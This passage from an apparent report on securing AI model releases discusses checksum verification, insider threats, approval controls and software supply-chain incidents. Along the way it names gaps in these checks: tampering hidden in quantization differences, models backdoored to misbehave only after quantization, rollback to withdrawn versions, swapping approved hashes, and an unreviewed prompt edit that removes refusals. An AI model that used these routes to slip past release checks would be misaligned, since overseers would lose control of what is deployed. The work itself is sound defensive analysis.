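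Enforcing the check also lets anyone who can damage the stored files keep the model from starting. This is a small problem when a company is launching a new model and the old one still works, but a bigger one when a service needs more copies of its current model to handle a sudden rise in demand.

Checksum checks take little time. In Kliukovkin's tests, a plain download of a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while a separate check after the download added 53%, or about 20 minutes. Neither method would take up a noticeable part of a 30-day notice period.

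### When the weights differ

Suppose reviewers approve a model on day 28 and the developer plans to release it on day 30. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Hand-over | File | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of outside testing | Weights at full precision | 7c41e09a | Approved |
| Copy to release storage | Weights at full precision | 7c41e09a | Match |
| Loading onto public servers | Quantized weights | e83b5f16 | Mismatch, so the release stops |

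Suppose a model's checksum doesn't match because an engineer quantized the model to run on cheaper servers. Nobody acted maliciously, but the reviewers tested a different file from the one users were about to get. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change is harmless, but it gives the developer a reason to test the quantized version before anyone uses it.

Harmless mismatches are common with quantized models. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories for these models on Hugging Face. None recorded all the settings that an outsider would need to repeat the conversion and confirm the result. When Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories using only the published information, they failed with every file in the most common format. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly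 on one kind of processor and five of eight on another.

One of those settings controls how a computer rounds intermediate results. Changing it altered a standard measure of the model's prediction quality by only 0.06% but still produced a different hash. Two honest engineers could therefore convert the same model and get files that don't match.

Liu and Tsai's results are a good argument against accepting files that are only nearly the same. Scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 140 million weights in a 70-billion-weight model, could go unnoticed among the normal differences between conversions. Their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted edit.

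A simpler solution is to convert the model first and have reviewers test and approve the converted file. This also protects against a model designed to behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Having an outsider repeat the conversion and compare hashes would not catch such a model, because the outsider would get the same bad file and the hashes would match.

### When the weights match

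Suppose the developer hasn't quantized anything, and the checksum is 7c41e09a at all three hand-overs. On day 29, an employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to refuse questions about laboratory methods. The signed list covers only the weights, so the release passes the check. Users then get answers to questions the model refused during the review.

A checksum of the model file would not have detected the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, because the prompt is not part of that file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues more generally that current methods check the model file and ignore most of the system that runs it.

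The developer could extend the checksum list to cover the system prompt, the filters and their settings, the tool definitions and the routing rules. But some text changes with every conversation, such as the date, search results or what the product remembers about a user. The developer can hash the template that this text goes into, but it can't approve the text in advance.

A longer list also stops releases more often. If engineers edit the prompt twice a day, they need a new approval each time, and they will soon want a way around the check. The developer could let one colleague approve a spelling instruction within minutes and send changes to refusals back to the safety team.

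The approved hashes also need protection. Kliukovkin's design assumes that the instructions for running the model are trustworthy. Anyone who can rewrite them can replace the expected hash with the hash of a different file, and that file would then pass the check.

### What a match leaves open

A matching checksum proves that two files are the same, but not that either is safe. If reviewers miss a dangerous ability, the model will still pass every later checksum check, because it is the same model they reviewed. GPT-4o's flattering update would have passed because OpenAI had approved it.

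An insider can also introduce a fault before anyone computes the model's first hash. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* gives the example of an employee who mislabels some of the images used to train an abuse-detection model, by mistake or on purpose. The trained model may miss certain kinds of abuse, and the developer would sign it as usual. In arguing for signing, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems.

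Signature checks also don't stop someone from restoring an old version. Suppose a developer withdraws version 3.1 because people can easily get past its safeguards. Its signature is still valid, so someone who controls the storage could put it back in place of version 3.2. Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and version as well as the signature, but he still lists protection against outdated versions as an open question.

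In Kliukovkin's design, the system verifies the model once, when it starts, so someone with enough access could alter the files afterwards. RAND (2024) recommends keeping a "gold image", a protected and hashed reference copy of security software, and frequently comparing it with the copies in use. RAND suggests that companies could extend this approach to the rest of the system. Repeated comparisons would shorten the time an altered file could stay in service.

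The main weakness is that outside reviewers normally can't run the comparison. The developer could give them the signed list on the last day of testing, but they have no access to the files on its servers. None of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard let outsiders verify that the model customers get is the one the company evaluated. Special hardware can sign a statement of which program it ran on which inputs, which Liu and Tsai describe as a separate way to connect a model to its source. Evaluators embedded in the company could also run the check. If a model's weights are open, anyone can download the files and compare them.

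### Controls on people and procedures

An insider who causes a harmful release may be malicious, pressured by someone else or careless. An outsider with an employee's password can look much the same to the company's systems. Other controls therefore limit what one account can do or make its actions easier to trace.

Two-person approval means one person can't make a sensitive change alone. In a guide based on interviews with 32 experts, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code. It stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for instance with an emergency override or by editing the files directly. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but someone got around it.

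The second person also has to understand the change. If approvers notice 60% of harmful changes, the other 40% still get through. An employee who wants to hide a harmful change can also ask a busy friend to approve it, so it helps if the system assigns the approver.

Separation of duties divides a process between people with different jobs. One person might write a new prompt, a second approve it and a third control the key that signs the list of approved checksums. The servers would accept only signed lists. Two-person approval would be much weaker if the person who wrote the prompt also held the signing key, because they could sign a version that nobody else had seen.

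RAND also recommends that security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, and admits that this could cause a significant delay. Such a review works like a short internal notice period. A start-up with six engineers may find it hard to divide the work this way, especially when one of them has to fix a fault at night.

Tamper-evident logs record who did what, in a form that makes later edits detectable. One method is to include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

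hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If someone deletes the record of a prompt change, every hash after it stops matching. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone outside the company. Sigstore, the system that Google recommends for signing models, keeps a public log that anyone can audit.

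A log doesn't stop a bad release by itself, but it may discourage an employee who knows the company will find out who made the change. It also helps investigators, and an outside auditor could use it to check a company's account of an "unauthorised" edit.

Staged rollout limits the damage from a change that has passed every other control. If a new version would cause 1,000 serious failures a day in a full release, giving it to 1% of users first would cause about ten a day. Because someone still has to notice those failures, staged rollout works well against crashes and obviously strange answers but badly against faults that appear only in rare circumstances or that users enjoy.

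Insider-threat programmes deal with the employees themselves. RAND recommends background checks, training in how to report suspicious behaviour and repeated screening of people with access to the weights. It cites an American defence report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for a team from several disciplines to handle insider incidents, similar to the programmes already required of American organisations that hold classified information. Executive Order 14409 mentions insider risk only in the government's handling of a developer's model.

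Monitoring staff is much less precise than comparing hashes. Suppose five of 5,000 employees plan to do harm, and a monitoring system flags 90% of such people and 2% of everyone else. It would flag four or five of the dangerous employees and about 100 innocent ones. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) finds that logging systems lack reliable signs of risky behaviour, and it also covers the privacy harms and legal limits of watching employees. A company would be sensible to secure its release process first, because a rule that applies to every change doesn't require it to guess who is dangerous.

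### SolarWinds, xz and CrowdStrike

Three well-known failures in ordinary software show how these controls can miss a harmful update. In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) analysed 106 reports on SolarWinds, xz Utils and a vulnerability in the program Log4j. They worked out which of 73 recommended security tasks would counter the attackers' methods.

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Attackers broke into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program and added malicious code there. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificates and sent it to customers in 2020, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

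Two-person approval of the source code would probably not have helped either, because the malicious code entered after that stage. The best check would have been for a separate team to rebuild the program from the same source and compare the results. This can work at scale. Liu and Tsai note that outsiders can now reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system. Checking AI weights this way would be far harder, because repeating a large training run is extremely expensive and small differences in the calculations could change the result. Developers could realistically apply this check to later steps, such as quantization.

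A trusted maintainer carried out the attack on xz Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had earned that role through about two years of useful work. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden way into users' computers. The releases carried a valid signature from Jia Tan, who was authorized to make them.

An independent second approver might have stopped the xz attack, but the project depended on very few volunteers, and the attacker had hidden much of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. One part was in the release package but not in the public source code. Comparing the two would have revealed the difference, but it might have seemed normal because release packages often contain extra files. Quantized models create the same problem because quantization changes the weights, so their files are expected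 to differ from the original model's.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the attack when he investigated why logins were about half a second slower than usual. By then the bad versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux and a few others that adopt new software quickly. Stable editions usually take new software later, and this delay worked like a staged rollout, but the discovery still depended on one unusually curious user.

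In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike had meant to send the file. Its automated checks had passed the file because they had a bug of their own.

A staged rollout would probably have prevented most of the harm. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers and stopped when their computers crashed, roughly 85,000 machines would have failed. The company released its main program in stages, but it sent these smaller files to everyone at once. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing new weights in stages but changing prompts and filters for all users at once.

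| Control | SolarWinds | xz Utils | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature check on the finished file | No, the company had signed it | No, a maintainer had signed it | No, it was the intended file |
| Comparison with an independent build | Probably | Possibly, if someone investigated the difference | No |
| Two-person approval | Probably not, if it covered only source code | Possibly | Probably not, since the automated checks had passed the file |
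| Tamper-evident log | Possibly, on the build system | Mainly useful afterwards | Mainly useful afterwards |
| Staged rollout | Probably not, because the malicious code stayed hidden for months | Partly, because stable editions waited | Yes, for most users |

These answers are judgements made in hindsight. Hamer and colleagues give the highest priority to limiting access by job role, monitoring systems and controlling connections between networks. Their ranking shows which tasks match the attackers' methods, not how many attacks each task would have stopped. They also found three useful tasks missing from all ten security frameworks they compared, so a company could follow every recommendation in them and still be vulnerable.

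Like the AI cases, these incidents don't include the times a check worked, because when a signature check rejects an altered file, the company may download it again and never tell anyone.

### How much harm the checks could prevent

An upper limit on the benefit comes from asking how many harmful releases involve an unapproved change. As a rough model, the share that the checks prevent is

R = s × c × d

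Suppose changes made between approval and release cause 20% of harmful releases, half of those changes affect something on the signed list, and a mismatch has a 95% chance of stopping the release. The checks would then prevent 9.5% of harmful releases. Stopping every release with a mismatch would raise this only to 10%, while extending the list to cover 90% of the changes would raise it to about 17%.

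These numbers are invented, but the cases in the previous section suggest that s may be small. At most two of the ten, both involving Grok, came from text that reviewers had apparently not approved. The share could be higher among incidents that companies keep secret, and it could rise if attackers start to see popular chatbots as a good way to reach millions of people.

### What studies of security controls have measured

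The strongest evidence on security controls comes from studies of organisations facing real attackers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) brings together 18 such studies, seven from academics and 11 from industry. The most effective measure was reducing the number of ways into a system, for example by switching off unneeded services. In one study, organisations that used such techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber-insurance claim. Installing security patches quickly was the second most effective measure.

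These results concern attacks in general, so they can't be applied directly to AI releases. However, the review's findings on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, are relevant to how companies introduce any control. Multi-factor authentication reduced break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but it had the smallest effect of 11 controls when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations. The review suggests that organisations may introduce it unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more skilful attackers.

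A company might run hash checks on its main product but exempt urgent updates, or leave the checks in warn mode for years. A survey would still count that company as having the control.

Comparing companies that use a control with companies that don't can also mislead. In another study in the review, 69% of the ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step hardly helps a company restore its files, so the companies that used one probably took other precautions too. Woods and Böhme explain in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can produce spurious results. A company that attracts many attacks may also buy more protection, which would make the protection look useless.

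A before-and-after study avoids some of these differences because it compares each organisation with its own past. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed 15 organisations that introduced sets of security controls. All of them had fewer incidents and responded faster. Four financial organisations improved relatively little, with reductions of 4% to 9%, probably because they already had strict controls.

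The result is encouraging but is weak evidence about any single measure, because the organisations introduced several together. If they acted after an unusually bad year, incidents might have fallen anyway. The study also tested general security measures, not checks on software releases.

Most research on insiders does not examine whether these controls prevent harmful releases. *A systematic literature review on insider threats* (2022) uses 37 main studies to describe the severity of the problem, insiders' techniques and existing defences. The studies listed in *Insider Threats Mitigation* (2024) include case studies, surveys and tests of detection systems. A test can show that a program recognises suspicious behaviour in recorded data, but to show that it prevents harm, researchers would also have to follow what managers do with the warnings.

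DORA's surveys come closer to testing approval by a second person, but they provide little evidence about whether a second approver would stop a malicious change.

Expert advice is weaker evidence than any of these studies, though it is the most specific to AI. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures a company should have than about which ones contribute most to security. They also disagreed sharply about how many employees should have access to the weights. RAND's guide concerns theft, so applying its advice to altered releases is reasonable but goes beyond what RAND set out to assess.

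The case for hash checks is good even without a study of their effect, because they add almost nothing to the cost of a release, and a developer that doesn't know which file it has released can't rely on its safety tests. More expensive measures, such as constantly monitoring employees, need better evidence.

### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could test staged checksum validation inside several AI companies. For the first three months, every product team would run the checks in warn mode to show how often unapproved differences occur. The researchers would then randomly choose half the teams to switch to enforce mode. The other teams would stay in warn mode for a year before switching. Random assignment would prevent the most careful teams from all ending up in the same group.

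The main outcome would be the number of releases in which users received a file, prompt or setting that differed from the approved one. A second outcome would be the number of harmful releases. A panel that did not know which group each team was in would judge harm against a written definition, such as a serious loss of data or a clear weakening of safeguards. If a warning revealed an immediate danger, an independent monitor would stop the release, and the researchers would record that case separately.

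Researchers should calculate the failure rate over every attempt to change the live product, including attempts the check blocked and changes the team then abandoned. If they counted only completed releases, blocking many bad changes would shrink the denominator and make a team's failure rate look worse than it should.

The table shows how many attempts each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with the usual 5% limit on false positives. The rates are invented.

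| Outcome | Rate in warn mode | Rate in enforce mode | Attempts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved difference reaches users | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,600 |
| Unapproved difference reaches users | 10 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | About 47,000 |
| Harmful release | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 | About 107,000 |

Five companies that each changed their products 20 times a day would make 36,500 changes in a year, enough to detect a large fall in unapproved differences. Detecting an equally large fall in harmful releases would take almost six years at that rate. The actual numbers needed would be higher, because changes by the same team aren't fully independent. A study limited to announced model updates would be far too small, since the Future Society's whole sample contained only 143.

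A smaller test could start much sooner. With permission from senior managers, testers could place a harmlessly altered file at randomly chosen hand-overs and record whether the release stopped. They should alter prompts and filter settings as well as weights. If they did this 300 times and the release stopped every time, the true miss rate would probably be below 1%. This test would measure d in the earlier formula, but not how often real insiders try to change a release.

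Both studies should also record how many stops were false alarms, how long each stop delayed a release and how often someone used an emergency override. If engineers saw 50 false alarms for every real problem, they might approve mismatches without looking. Researchers should also watch the parts of the system that the list leaves out, because an insider who knows the company checks the weights could change a tool instead.
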